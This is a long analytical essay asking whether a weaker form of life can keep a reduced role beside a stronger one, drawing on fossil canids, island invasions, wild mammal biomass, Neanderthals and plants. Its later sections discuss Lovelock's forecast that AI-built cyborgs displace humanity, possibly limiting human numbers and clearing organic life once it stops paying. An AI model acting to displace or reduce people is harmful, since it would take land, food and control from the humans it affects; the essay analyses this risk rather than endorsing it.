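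These microbes have had a reduced role for longer than any other group described here. Nobody knows what proportion of them survived the change, because microbes leave few identifiable fossils. An oxygen-free refuge preserved their general way of life, but most of the original kinds may have died out.

### Dogs and cats in North America

The best-known evidence that one group of animals outcompeted another comes from the dog family, which arose in North America about 40 million years ago. *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015) reports that more than 30 dog species lived there at the family's peak, about 22 million years ago, compared with nine today. Two of the family's three main branches, the hesperocyonines and the borophagines ("bone crushers"), are extinct. Every living dog, wolf and fox belongs to the third branch, the canines.

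In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015) tested whether competition, climate or changes in body size explained this sequence. They used about 1,500 fossil finds of 120 species in the dog family and 744 finds of 115 species from five other carnivore families, including cats and bears (Alisson 2015, *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*). They estimated when each species appeared and died out, then looked for links between the diversity of one group and the rates at which species in another appeared and died out.

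The researchers concluded that the hesperocyonines were outcompeted first. The borophagines started out smaller but grew until the two groups were similar in size, and probably in what they hunted. Hesperocyonine extinctions rose between 20 and 10 million years ago. The borophagines, a group of some 30 to 40 species, began to decline after cats arrived from Eurasia and were gone by about 4 million years ago. Cats seem to have raised the extinction rate of both groups. The canines kept losing species too, but new ones replaced them, and the researchers found no sign that cats had harmed them. They suspect the canines lived differently enough to avoid the worst of the competition, which would fit the theory well.

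The dates are less secure than this account suggests. Alisson puts the arrival of cats at about 20 million years ago. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* puts it at about 10 million, after a "cat gap" in which few animals other than dogs were large, specialized meat-eaters. If the later date is right, cats came too late to explain the hesperocyonines' losses, though they could still have contributed to the borophagines' extinction. According to the same paper, overlapping diversity curves can't establish competition without evidence that the animals used similar resources.

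*Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, a newer study whose data appeared in March 2026, looks for that evidence in the dog family itself by measuring how crowded the family was at each point in its history. The researchers worked out which species lived at the same time and in the same areas, then used teeth and body size to estimate how similar their ways of life were. Early on, while the family was still expanding, new species formed more slowly when the family was more crowded. They found no link between crowding and extinction.

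This result weakens the claim that one branch of the dog family drove another to extinction, but doesn't rule it out, because an average for the whole family could miss a severe effect on one branch. The study measured crowding only among dogs, so it provides no evidence about cats. The 2015 study counted rival species, which gives a rare specialist on the other side of the continent the same weight as a close neighbour. The newer measure is therefore better for the question it addresses, but nobody has yet applied it to dogs and cats together.

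### Surviving a crisis and dying out later

Borophagines and cats lived on the same continent for between 6 and 16 million years, depending on when cats arrived. For most of that time, their coexistence could have looked stable. The palaeontologist David Jablonski used the phrase "dead clade walking" for a group that survives a mass extinction but never recovers its diversity, and then dwindles or dies out. The borophagines' decline did not follow a mass extinction, but it similarly shows how hard it is to tell a group that will survive from one that is dying out.

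A late death doesn't by itself show that the crisis, or a rival, left the group with a lasting weakness. Small clades often die out by chance. Suppose that each species has the same probability of splitting into two in any short period as it has of dying out, and that both happen at an average rate of r per million years. The probability that a clade of n species has completely disappeared after t million years is then

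(rt / (1 + rt))ⁿ

Condamine and colleagues used the conifer family tree to estimate speciation and extinction rates. In their constant-rate model, both are close to 0.2. With r = 0.2 and t = 20, the fraction is 4/5, so the probability is 0.8ⁿ. A clade of thirty species would have about a 0.1% chance of dying out within 20 million years. If a disaster left it with three species, the chance would be 51%, even if conditions returned to normal immediately and no competitor appeared.

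To show that the survivors had some further problem, a researcher has to find that they died out faster than expected for so few species. The formula assumes that species survive or die out independently, so it understates the danger if one drought or predator can strike all three at once. In either case, the initial loss of species still endangers the clade long after the cause of that loss has gone.

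Some groups recover. The brachiopod orders that survived the Permian extinction regained their earlier diversity, though this took most of the next hundred million years. South America's native hoofed mammals, once highly varied, eventually died out. Most had disappeared before the continent joined North America, but a few large ones, such as the rhinoceros-like *Toxodon*, lasted until around the end of the last ice age.

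### Moravec's claim about South America

Those hoofed mammals are part of the example behind Moravec's "almost never" claim. He says northern mammals wiped out their southern rivals within a few thousand years. The idea that the two groups competed directly has had prominent supporters, including the biologist E. O. Wilson, whom New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes describing two "closely similar dynasties" that met when the continents joined.

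South America's early mammals included placentals as well as marsupials, contrary to Moravec's version. *South American Fossil Mammals* divides most of them into marsupials, native hoofed mammals and xenarthrans, the group that contains sloths and armadillos. The last two groups were placentals, so the continent's counterparts of deer belonged to the same broad group as the northern mammals that supposedly outclassed them.

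The timing is a bigger problem. The pouched predators that Moravec likened to tigers were sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials. The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin* explains that sparassodonts and native hoofed mammals were already largely gone when North American mammals arrived, and that the supposed competitors probably never met. South American mammals had suffered badly by around 5 million years ago. Northern carnivores then moved into territory that its previous occupants had vacated, and diversified there.

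The exchange took millions of years. According to Courthouse News, it began roughly 10 million years ago, with some animals crossing before the land bridge was complete, and peaked during the ice ages of the past 2.6 million years. About three million years ago, ground sloths and armadillos were moving north as peccaries and others moved south, according to Science News' *Why South America's ancient mammals may have lost out to northern counterparts*. The study it covers attributes part of the imbalance to the earlier extinctions, which left fewer southern mammals to make the journey.

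Many southern mammals also survived. South America still has more than 90 species of marsupial, along with sloths, armadillos and anteaters. Competition may have harmed some other southern mammals, since better dates for sparassodonts and hoofed mammals don't show what happened to every rodent or opossum. Moravec chose this as his main example, but the most dramatic extinctions in it probably had causes other than competition.

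His general claim also has a logical weakness. If a species' disappearance is the only evidence that its competitor was superior, then by definition no species survives a superior competitor. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of superiority, such as growth rate or efficiency, and such measures don't always predict the outcome. Guo and colleagues say that bivalves' physiological advantages do not guarantee their dominance where they live alongside brachiopods.

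Moravec's "almost never" is probably wrong about clades. Brachiopods, conifers, ferns, dogs and South American marsupials all still exist, though researchers study these groups because they are famous, and nobody has drawn a random sample of encounters to calculate a survival rate. Silvestro and colleagues remark that biologists generally consider competition between entire clades rare, and Birks describes the evidence for it in plants as very rare. Fossils tell us much less about single species, because a local population that a rival wiped out in a few centuries would usually leave no trace of the encounter. Moravec could be closer to the truth at that scale, but the evidence would have to come from invasions people have observed.

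## What happens to living species when a stronger newcomer arrives?

People have carried thousands of species to islands, often recently enough that naturalists know what lived there before. Each introduction is a natural experiment in which researchers can count how many of the native species are left.

### Plants and birds on islands

In a 2008 paper, the ecologist Dov Sax and the marine biologist Steven Gaines compared what happened to plants and animals on islands. In New Zealand, 2,069 foreign plant species had naturalized, or begun spreading on their own (The New York Times, 2008). They outnumbered the native species, yet botanists had documented only three extinctions of native plants. Sax and Gaines found that other oceanic islands also had roughly one naturalized plant species for every native one and had lost few natives, so the number of plant species on a typical island had about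 doubled.

New Zealand's birds fared much worse. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* reports that the country has lost 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived, and links more than half of those losses to introduced mammalian predators. In a 2002 paper with James Brown, Sax and Gaines found that islands had gained about as many foreign land bird species as they had lost native ones. An island may therefore have about as many bird species as before, even though many of the original ones are extinct.

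The main difference between plants and birds is that foreign plants mostly compete with native plants for light, water and space, while rats, cats and stoats eat birds and their eggs. Many island birds had evolved without such predators, and some nested on the ground or couldn't fly. A native plant that loses the best ground, however, can often survive on a rocky slope.

A predator can also wipe out prey that has become too rare to feed it. Gause's *Didinium* starved after eating all the *Paramecium*, but cats that live mainly on rabbits can stay numerous while they eat the last few parrots.

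### Killing and competing

Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, implicated thirty species of introduced mammalian predator in 58% of all modern bird, mammal and reptile extinctions. The species lost were 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles, according to The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world’s animals to extinction*. Rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, and some involved both.

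Most newcomers do far less harm. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a review for IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) counted more than 37,000 foreign species established around the world. They found evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them, including 6% of the plants and 14% of the vertebrates. These figures are probably too low, because the effects of many newcomers have never been studied.

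A rough comparison suggests that competition from invasive species is a common cause of decline in native species but a much rarer cause of extinction. In the IPBES review, competition accounted for 24% of the ways in which invasive species harmed native ones, and predation for 18%. If the two were equally deadly, competitors should have caused at least as many extinctions as predators, but *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that foreign predators are far more likely than foreign competitors to drive native species extinct. Part of the difference may be that predation is easier to recognise, because it can leave remains, while competition may shrink a plant population slowly over a century.

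Plants that have died out were not necessarily outcompeted by foreign plants. *Scientists' warning* lists foreign species as one cause of 39 out of 153 plant extinctions, but foreign species include grazing animals and diseases as well as plants. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) found no native plant whose global extinction was entirely or directly attributable to foreign plants.

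The evidence on habitat conversion is less clear. *Scientists' warning* ranks invasive species as the most frequent cause of recorded extinctions, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. Roy and colleagues say invasive species contributed to 60% of extinctions but were the only cause of 16%, so most of those species also faced another threat. Clearing a forest for farmland can leave a species in a few scattered patches, where a predator or a bad winter then wipes it out. Habitat conversion therefore often contributes to an extinction even when something else killed the last animals.

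Rats may be an exception to the idea that competitors leave survivors. Roy and colleagues name the black rat as the only cause of the extinction of two species of rice rat in the Galápagos, which presumably needed some of the same food. Black rats also replaced two native rats on Christmas Island, but *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (Woinarski, Legge and colleagues, 2026) attributes those losses to the newcomers together with disease. A competitor that carries a disease can kill its rival even when there is enough food for both.

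### Did cats and foxes kill Australia's mammals?

Woinarski and colleagues count at least 40 extinctions among Australia's about 340 kinds of mammal since European colonization in 1788. These make up more than a third of the world's 113 modern mammal extinctions. Europeans brought cats that year and foxes in the 1870s, and most biologists blame these two predators for most of the losses.

Arian Wallach and Erick Lundgren disputed this in 2025. They compared the last record of each native population with the arrival of cats and foxes. Many populations seemed to have disappeared before the predators arrived, which would rule the predators out as the cause. They also checked whether native mammals recovered where people controlled predators and were scarcer where predators were common, and found no compelling evidence that the predators had caused the extinctions.

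Woinarski and colleagues reanalysed the dates and found that the last records came an average of 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes. The uncertainty range for foxes includes zero. A last record is also a poor guide to when an animal died out, especially in deserts that collectors seldom visited. Aboriginal people who lived there often remembered animals surviving long after the last museum specimen was collected.

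Cats reached many places at about the same time as other changes that Europeans brought, so an extinction that followed the cats' arrival could have another cause. A better test is to release native mammals and see whether they survive. Woinarski and colleagues report that releases of vulnerable species tend to succeed where people have removed or excluded cats and foxes, and fail elsewhere. Several species that disappeared from the mainland also survived on islands with neither predator. This is strong evidence that predation keeps these species from returning, and it makes predation the most likely cause of many of the original losses.

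### Why competitors often leave survivors

To displace its rival, a competitor has to be better at using whatever the rival lives on, and it is hard to be better everywhere. A plant that puts more into its roots has less to put into seeds, so a strong competitor may be slow to reach new ground. Ecologists call such compromises trade-offs. If all species face the same trade-offs, a newcomer can beat a native species in some conditions but not all.

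Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, used a model to ask what would happen if people helped a plant escape a trade-off. The model has twenty species, ranked from the best competitor to the worst. A better competitor can take over any site that a worse one occupies, but the worse competitors spread faster and live on sites the others haven't reached. If pᵢ is the share of sites that species i occupies, then

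dpᵢ/dt = (cᵢpᵢ + hᵢ) × (1 − Pᵢ) − (mᵢ + Tᵢ) × pᵢ

Here cᵢ is how fast species i spreads from the sites it already has, hᵢ is seed arriving from outside sources such as gardens, and mᵢ is the death rate. Pᵢ is the share of sites that species i can't colonize because it or a superior competitor already holds them. Tᵢ is the rate at which superior competitors take its sites. With no outside seed, all twenty species coexist.

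Catford and colleagues then supplied the tenth-ranked species with outside seed. At seed supply rates of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, it eventually drove three, five and seven of the ten weaker competitors extinct. The nine stronger competitors were unaffected. Lowering a newcomer's death rate had a similar effect. A plant's death rate can fall when it leaves its diseases behind. In the United States, 473 naturalized European plants carried, on average, 84% fewer kinds of fungi than they did at home.

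The simulations show how a competitor could wipe out other species, but not how often this happens in nature. Catford and colleagues note that most introduced species never become dominant. But a competitor with outside help can upset a very long-standing arrangement, and the losses may come long after it arrives.

### Extinction debt

The main reply to Sax and Gaines's evidence is that native plants may still be dying out, a possibility Sax and Gaines raised themselves. The number of species that will eventually disappear because of past changes is called an extinction debt.

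*Plant invasions and extinction debts* (Gilbert and Levine, 2013) examines native plants in Californian grassland, where foreign grasses have taken over most of the ground. The native plants survive in scattered patches of poor habitat. Gilbert and Levine combined field experiments with models of how plants disappear from patches and recolonize them. Smaller patches produce less seed and lose their plants more often, and seeds from elsewhere have more difficulty reaching isolated patches. A species can therefore decline across the whole landscape even if no foreign grass ever enters the patches where it survives. Gilbert and Levine found that extinction could take hundreds of years.

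In the University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, Gilbert describes the patches as "islands of native plants" surrounded by exotic ones. He suggests creating new patches between them, also in habitat too poor for the invaders, so that seeds can spread from patch to patch.

Local losses give some support to the idea of an extinction debt. Downey and Richardson describe a site in New Zealand that a foreign vine had invaded. After 26 years, researchers could no longer find 24% of the native plant species there. The missing species included 37% of the herbs but none of the tall trees, which may live too long to show the effect. Some plants also survive as buried seed for decades or even centuries, so botanists may not be able to tell whether a species is gone. Downey and Richardson therefore propose tracking six stages of decline, from a population in which deaths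 exceed births to the loss of the last seed.

*Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, a study of 147 fragments of European grassland, found a similar delay after habitat loss. The number of long-lived specialist plant species in a fragment matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests that some would eventually die out there. Short-lived butterflies showed no such delay over about 40 years. Differences in lifespan, as well as the difference between competition and predation, may therefore explain part of the contrast between island plants and birds.

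The small number of extinctions so far is consistent with either a large extinction debt or none. Estimates of the debt depend on models that project centuries ahead, and conditions may change before then. There is good evidence that some plants are declining in their refuges, but it doesn't show that most of New Zealand's native plants will decline too. The claim that "competition seldom exterminates" fairly describes the past few centuries, but it is much less certain to hold in the future.

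### People as the newcomer

Humans compete with other mammals for land, hunt them, and replace their habitat with farms. One measure of the result is biomass, the total weight of a group's living members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million, compared with about 390 million for people and about 630 million for livestock.

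A second study by Greenspoon and other researchers found that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million, according to Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that humans and domesticated mammals together now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes, up from around 200 million in 1850. Wild mammals' share of all mammal biomass therefore fell from about half to about 5%.

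The figures for wild mammals are uncertain, particularly for 1850. Luca Santini and two colleagues criticized the 2023 estimate and instead multiplied local population densities by the area where each species lives, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al*, by the original team (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), objects that this would mean eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by twenty to one. The objection is a good one, because researchers tend to measure densities where animals are common. Even adding all 55 million tonnes to the original estimate would only raise the wild share to about a tenth.

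People and their livestock gained about 900 million tonnes of body mass after 1850, more than six times what wild mammals lost, mainly by increasing the food supply. Our World in Data points to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer and more productive crops, sources of energy that wild animals couldn't use. In terms of the competition equations, people raised their own carrying capacity and lowered that of most wild mammals by taking their land. The world can now feed several times the mass of mammals it could in 1850, but this didn't protect the wild mammals that had no access to the extra food.

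The biomass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of hunting rather than farming. Commercial hunting of great whales stopped about forty years ago, but the Weizmann Institute of Science describes their recovery as very partial.

Most mammal species have survived so far. About 2% have gone extinct in modern times, with 113 species lost and roughly 5,000 species of wild land mammal alive today. But the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% since 1850, so it isn't yet clear that they have a stable reduced role as a group.

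### Survival through usefulness

A few mammals multiplied because people wanted their meat, milk, wool or work. Cattle alone make up 38% of all mammal biomass, and farmed pigs weigh as much as all the world's whales, seals and other marine mammals combined. Farmers create a niche for these animals by clearing land, growing feed, protecting them from predators and breeding replacements, and they enlarge it whenever demand rises.

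Being useful to people protects domesticated species, but not their wild relatives. Cattle are descended from the aurochs, a large wild ox. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627, while more than a billion cattle are alive today. A useful species can also lose its place when people find a substitute, as working horses did.

The number of animals is a poor guide to how well they live. Farmers choose how many to keep based on total profit, which can reward crowding. Suppose a shed of 20,000 chickens makes a profit of 30 pence a bird, or £6,000. Adding another 5,000 makes all the birds less healthy and cuts the profit to 26 pence each, but the farmer now makes £6,500. Breeding can also do harm, since chickens that grow very quickly often develop painful leg problems.

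Some farm animals live well, with plenty of food and less danger than they would face in the wild. Whether a farm animal lives this well depends on the law, customers and the individual farmer.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals were among the closest relatives modern humans ever met. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. But some of their DNA survives, because the two groups had children together.

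Leonardo Iasi and colleagues dated this interbreeding in *Neandertal ancestry through time* (2024), using more than 300 ancient and present-day human genomes. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits whole chromosomes from each parent. Later generations shuffle these into shorter and shorter pieces, so the length of the Neanderthal pieces shows how many generations have passed. Most of the interbreeding that left traces in people today took place between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Natural selection then removed many of the Neanderthal genes, mostly within about a hundred generations.

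People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 1–2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Across more than six billion people, that adds up to roughly 100 million Neanderthal genomes' worth of DNA, far more than existed when Neanderthals were alive. Much of it is copies of the same fragments, and nobody living is a Neanderthal. A people's DNA can therefore survive even when the people and their way of life are completely lost.

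Modern humans had also passed genes to Neanderthals long before the Neanderthals disappeared. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans over the past 200,000 years* (2024), Liming Li and colleagues estimated that 2.5–3.7% of the Neanderthal genome came from earlier modern humans. After accounting for this, they lowered their estimate of the Neanderthals' effective population, roughly the number contributing to the next generation, from about 3,400 to 2,400.

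A population that small could have been vulnerable to competition, disease, a change in climate or bad luck, and the genetic evidence doesn't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show what happened to most Neanderthals. A 2% share of Neanderthal ancestry could result if every Neanderthal joined a modern human population about fifty times as large, or if a few joined a smaller one while the rest died childless.

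### What conservation has saved

People are unusual among newcomers in sometimes protecting the species they displace. *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (Bolam et al., 2020) estimated that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions since 1993, and that about three to four times as many species would have died out without it. These figures depend on experts' judgements about what would otherwise have happened to the most threatened species, but the experts knew how few animals were left and what was killing them.

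Removing predators from islands has been especially effective. Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded. On continents, eradication is often impossible because the area is too large and more animals can walk in. Most attempts to remove or contain invaders in the sea have failed.

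Roy and colleagues estimate that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019. Of that, 8%, or about $34 billion, went on managing them, although much of this spending presumably protected crops and human health instead of wildlife. Nearly half of all countries invested nothing in managing invasions. Conservationists kill large numbers of rats, cats and foxes, which some people consider wrong even when it saves a rarer species.

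Protection can also leave a species dependent on its protectors. New Zealand's kākāpō, a flightless parrot, was down to 51 birds in 1995. Conservationists moved the birds to islands without predators, fitted them with radio transmitters and gave extra food to breeding females. There are now more than 200 kākāpō, but they are safe only while people keep rats and stoats off those islands.

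## Do plants show that a slower form of life can survive beneath a faster one?

The kākāpō depends on people, who could live without it. Plants are in a much stronger position, because animals would starve without them. In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock suggested that people might be in a similar position to plants once machines think far faster than people do.

### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis is that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. The sun has grown brighter over billions of years, yet the planet has stayed cool enough to live on, and Lovelock thought life was a large part of the reason. In an interview with Bryan Appleyard, a journalist who helped him finish *Novacene*, he compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which, unlike the roof, can cool itself by evaporating water.

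Lovelock expected AI systems to design their own successors, which would evolve into cyborgs. The word usually means a mixture of flesh and machine, but he used it for self-sufficient beings made entirely of engineered materials. In Powell's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, he says that people think 10,000 times faster than plants and that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that ratio, waiting a minute for a person's answer would feel to a cyborg like waiting about a week. The figure for plants is loose, since plants don't think in any ordinary sense, but the comparison illustrates how slow and passive people might seem to cyborgs.

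Lovelock did not expect a war between the two. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from the book, he argued that "initially at least" the cyborgs will need people and the rest of organic life to keep the Earth cool. He hoped organic life could enjoy "a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the transition". He thought cyborg scientists might put live humans on display, like the plants Londoners go to see at Kew Gardens.

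The later stages of Lovelock's forecast are much bleaker. According to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, he thought the cyborgs might eventually rebuild the planet to suit themselves, since they would need neither oxygen nor water. They might replace green plants with photovoltaic ones and grow trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would then plummet, and organic Gaia would "probably die". He didn't imagine the cyborgs would grieve. Lovelock was cheerful about all this, but he was predicting that people would survive for a time, not that they would have a lasting reduced role.

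### Why plants are still here

Plants are an attractive comparison because they have done so well. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, animals about 2 billion and people about 0.06 billion, so plants outweigh animals by more than 200 to one. About 70% of plant mass is stems and trunks, which are mostly inactive wood, but roots and leaves still hold about 150 billion tonnes of carbon.

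But animals never took over the plants' role. Plants use sunlight to build sugars, and animals get that energy by eating plants or other animals. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* cites a long-standing estimate that about 10% of the energy passes from each level of the food chain to the next. If the plants in a meadow make 1,000 units of energy available, the rabbits and insects that eat them can pass on about 100, and the foxes and birds that eat those animals can pass on about 10. Animals, the faster form of life, are scarcer than plants on land partly because so little of the energy reaches them.

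At sea, unlike on land, consumers outweigh producers. About 1 billion tonnes of producers, most of them microscopic, support about 5 billion tonnes of consumers. Bar-On and colleagues explain that the producers can replace themselves within days, while some of the fish live for years, so a small stock that grows quickly can feed a larger one that grows slowly. Sea animals depend on these producers as completely as rabbits depend on grass. The relative weight of two groups is therefore a poor guide to which one needs the other.

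A rough calculation suggests why animals don't capture light themselves, as plants do. A person uses about 100 watts. A square metre of ground in a fairly sunny place receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and WashU's *Turning plants into power houses* says that crops typically store about 1% of it. Green skin that worked as well as a crop would supply about 2 watts per square metre, so a person would need 50 square metres of it in the sun. An animal carrying that much leaf could hardly move and would live much as a tree does.

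Plants are therefore not displaced incumbents, because they never lost their main role. One test is whether the stronger party would suffer if the weaker one disappeared. Flowering plants would have more room if all the conifers vanished, but nearly all animals would die if all the plants did. Plants are good evidence that a slow form of life can last when a faster one cannot live without it, but very weak evidence about what happens to a form of life that has become unnecessary.

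### What would people supply?

The cooling in Lovelock's argument comes from trees, algae and other organisms that people had no part in making. People are warming the planet by burning fossil fuels, and Lovelock told Powell that "there's just too many of us". Meehan Crist, reviewing *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, objects that it is "not at all clear" that people are needed to control the climate. An AI that wanted organic life for its cooling would have a reason to keep forests and plankton, and might also have a reason to limit the number of people.

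Lovelock told Appleyard that people would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do". The obvious useful things are building power stations, making chips and repairing machines, and AI systems depend on people for all of these today. As Butler saw, that dependence ends once machines can do these jobs themselves. Looking after forests would be useful too, but a machine that could run a chip factory could presumably plant trees.

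Being interesting is a different kind of protection. The visitors to Kew don't need most of the plants they look at, so the cyborgs' curiosity about people might outlast people's usefulness. But a botanical garden needs only a few specimens of each species. Curiosity of this kind could preserve humanity while giving nobody a reason to keep billions of people alive. (AI might also spare resources for people because it cared about them, but that would owe nothing to the comparison with plants.)

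Even the forests might not be safe for long, because machines would need organic life less as their engineering improved. Lovelock argued that cyborgs and people share an interest in a cool planet because neither could tolerate temperatures above about 50°C. That limit is doubtful for machines, since carmakers already use chips rated for more than 100°C. Lovelock himself also suggested that cyborgs might cool the Earth by covering large areas with mirrors, which would replace some of the cooling that trees provide.

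### What people did to plants

People depend completely on plants, yet they have removed about half of the world's vegetation by weight. *Unexpectedly large impact of forest management and grazing on global vegetation biomass* (Erb, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) compares seven maps of the carbon in today's vegetation with six reconstructions of what would grow in the present climate if nobody used the land. The maps average 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and the reconstructions average 916 billion. Pairing each map with each reconstruction gives 42 estimates of the reduction, and the middle half of them lie between 43% and 55%.

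People have probably destroyed less than this, because some of the missing carbon is extra growth that unused land would have gained as conditions changed. However, Bar-On and colleagues also conclude, partly from a worldwide count of trees, that plant biomass has roughly halved since before civilization began.

Turning wild land into fields, pasture and towns accounts for 53–58% of the difference Erb and colleagues found. The rest comes from land that still looks natural, such as logged forests and grazed grasslands. The converted land holds only about a tenth of the carbon it could. These forests and grasslands cover twice the area and hold 60–69% of the carbon they could.

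Erb and colleagues estimate that plants grow only about 10% less each year than they would without people, but that carbon stays in living plants for half as long on average. People have replaced woods that might have stood for centuries with plantations they fell every few decades or wheat fields they harvest every year. The amount of carbon in vegetation is roughly the yearly growth multiplied by the time carbon stays there, so a little under half of the original stock remains (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45).

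People's dependence on plants thus protected plant growth much better than it protected existing plants. Farmers needed grain and had no use for an ancient forest on good soil. Crops benefited, as cattle did, but crops still make up only about 2% of plant biomass. If AI needed something from people, it might similarly keep the part of human life that supplied it and change the rest.

*The mother of all battles* describes a later study by Elhacham and colleagues, who found that the mass of buildings, roads and other human-made things was about 3% of the mass of living things in the 1900s and roughly equaled it by the 2020s. Comparing mass exaggerates how much buildings compete with plants for land, because a tall building is heavy but covers little ground. Farming has displaced far more vegetation than building has.

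### Leaves and solar panels

People have done more damage to plants than any other animal, but they still have to leave enough of them to eat. A machine that runs on electricity doesn't need plants for food, and it can get its energy from the same sunlight more efficiently than they can. *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* calculates a ceiling of 4.6% for plants that use C3 photosynthesis, the most common kind. Dismukes (2025) reports that commercial corn, sugarcane and oil palm turn only 0.26% to 0.5% of the sunlight on their fields into biomass. According to a 2026 release from the Fraunhofer solar research institute, carried by the news service idw, solar panels on sale today convert about 24%, and ordinary silicon cells have a physical limit of 29.4%.

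Comparing a single solar panel with a field of crops overstates the panel's advantage, because solar farms have gaps between the rows and lose energy to heat, dirt and wiring. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, used data from more than 600 large solar farms and found that these farms typically turn 4.1–5.6% of the sunlight on their land into electricity. That is still at least eight times the efficiency Dismukes found for crops.

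Plants store their energy, while a panel's electricity has to be used at once or stored elsewhere. WashU describes a fairer comparison, in which panels power a device that splits water to make hydrogen fuel. This combination stores about 10% of the sunlight's energy over a year, against about 1% for a typical crop. *Comparing photosynthetic and photovoltaic efficiencies and recognizing the potential for improvement* reports that plants come within a factor of two or three of the panels for short periods in ideal conditions. Plants also build and repair themselves, which no solar panel does yet.

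The difference already affects land values. Sturchio, Gallaher and Grodsky (2025), in *Ecologically informed solar enables a sustainable energy transition in US croplands*, calculate that one hectare of solar panels produces as much energy as about 31 hectares of corn grown for ethanol. They cite estimates that American landowners can earn three to four times as much per acre from a solar lease as from most crops. Adeh, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Solar PV Power Potential is Greatest Over Croplands*, found that the best places for panels tend to be existing cropland, after accounting for sunshine, temperature, wind and humidity.

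Sunlight is plentiful. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that the world's solar panels, crops, wild plants and plankton together use about 0.5% of the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. Water and nutrients limit most plants more than light does, and panels need very little of either. Machines could therefore put their panels in deserts or on roofs, where they would displace few plants, or rely on nuclear power. Panels and plants can even share a field, since many crops grow better with some shade. Sturchio and colleagues recommend sowing native plants among the panels, which would let these plants live on the same land that powers the machines.

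This arrangement works while there are few panels or somebody wants the plants there. Clamons points out that if solar power kept growing at its current exponential rate, by about 2070 panels would have to absorb more light than Earth receives. He therefore expects the growth to level off, as it must. As in the competition equations, the plants' safety would depend on where the growth stopped.

### When keeping the weaker party stops paying

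The difference between animals and machines can be put as a simple sum. Suppose the stronger party controls an area of land L and leaves an area L₁ of it to organic life. Each hectare of organic life supports b units of the stronger party, for example by feeding or cooling it. Each hectare that it converts to its own use supports s units. Its carrying capacity is then

K₂ = bL₁ + s(L − L₁)

Leaving one more hectare to organic life changes this by b − s. For animals as a whole, s is close to zero because they can't live on sunlight and bare ground alone. They lose whenever a hectare of plants disappears, even if they are too shortsighted to leave the plants alone. For solar-powered machines, s may be large, and it rises as panels improve. The value of b depends on what organic life still does for the machines, and it falls whenever they find a substitute. Once b is less than s, the land could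 support more machines if they cleared it.

The value of b can differ between hectares. The last forest on Earth might be worth a great deal as a source of cooling or useful chemicals, while the millionth square kilometre adds little. The stronger party would then gain by clearing forest only until b rose to s. Organic life would keep a reduced role, which would be fairly stable if b and s stopped changing. But improvements in technology would keep changing how b compares with s, and in Lovelock's later stages b falls so far that no forest is left.

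People would be exposed to this in two ways, because they need land for themselves and for the plants they eat. If panels replaced crops, people could go hungry even though the machines did not need food. But solar power might also help feed them. Leger and colleagues examined a process that uses solar electricity to make hydrogen, methanol or formate, feeds this to bacteria, and extracts protein for people to eat. The best version turns about 0.4% of the sunlight into food. Maize yields about 2,640 kilocalories, or roughly 3 kilowatt-hours, per square metre a year, which is 0.2% of the sunlight in a place that receives 1,500 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year.

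The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the equipment, and few people would want to live mainly on bacterial protein. But if the calculation is roughly right, the machinery that could take land from crops could also feed people on less land. That would make it easier to keep people alive, if somebody wanted to, but it would not make them more useful to the machines.

### Mitochondria

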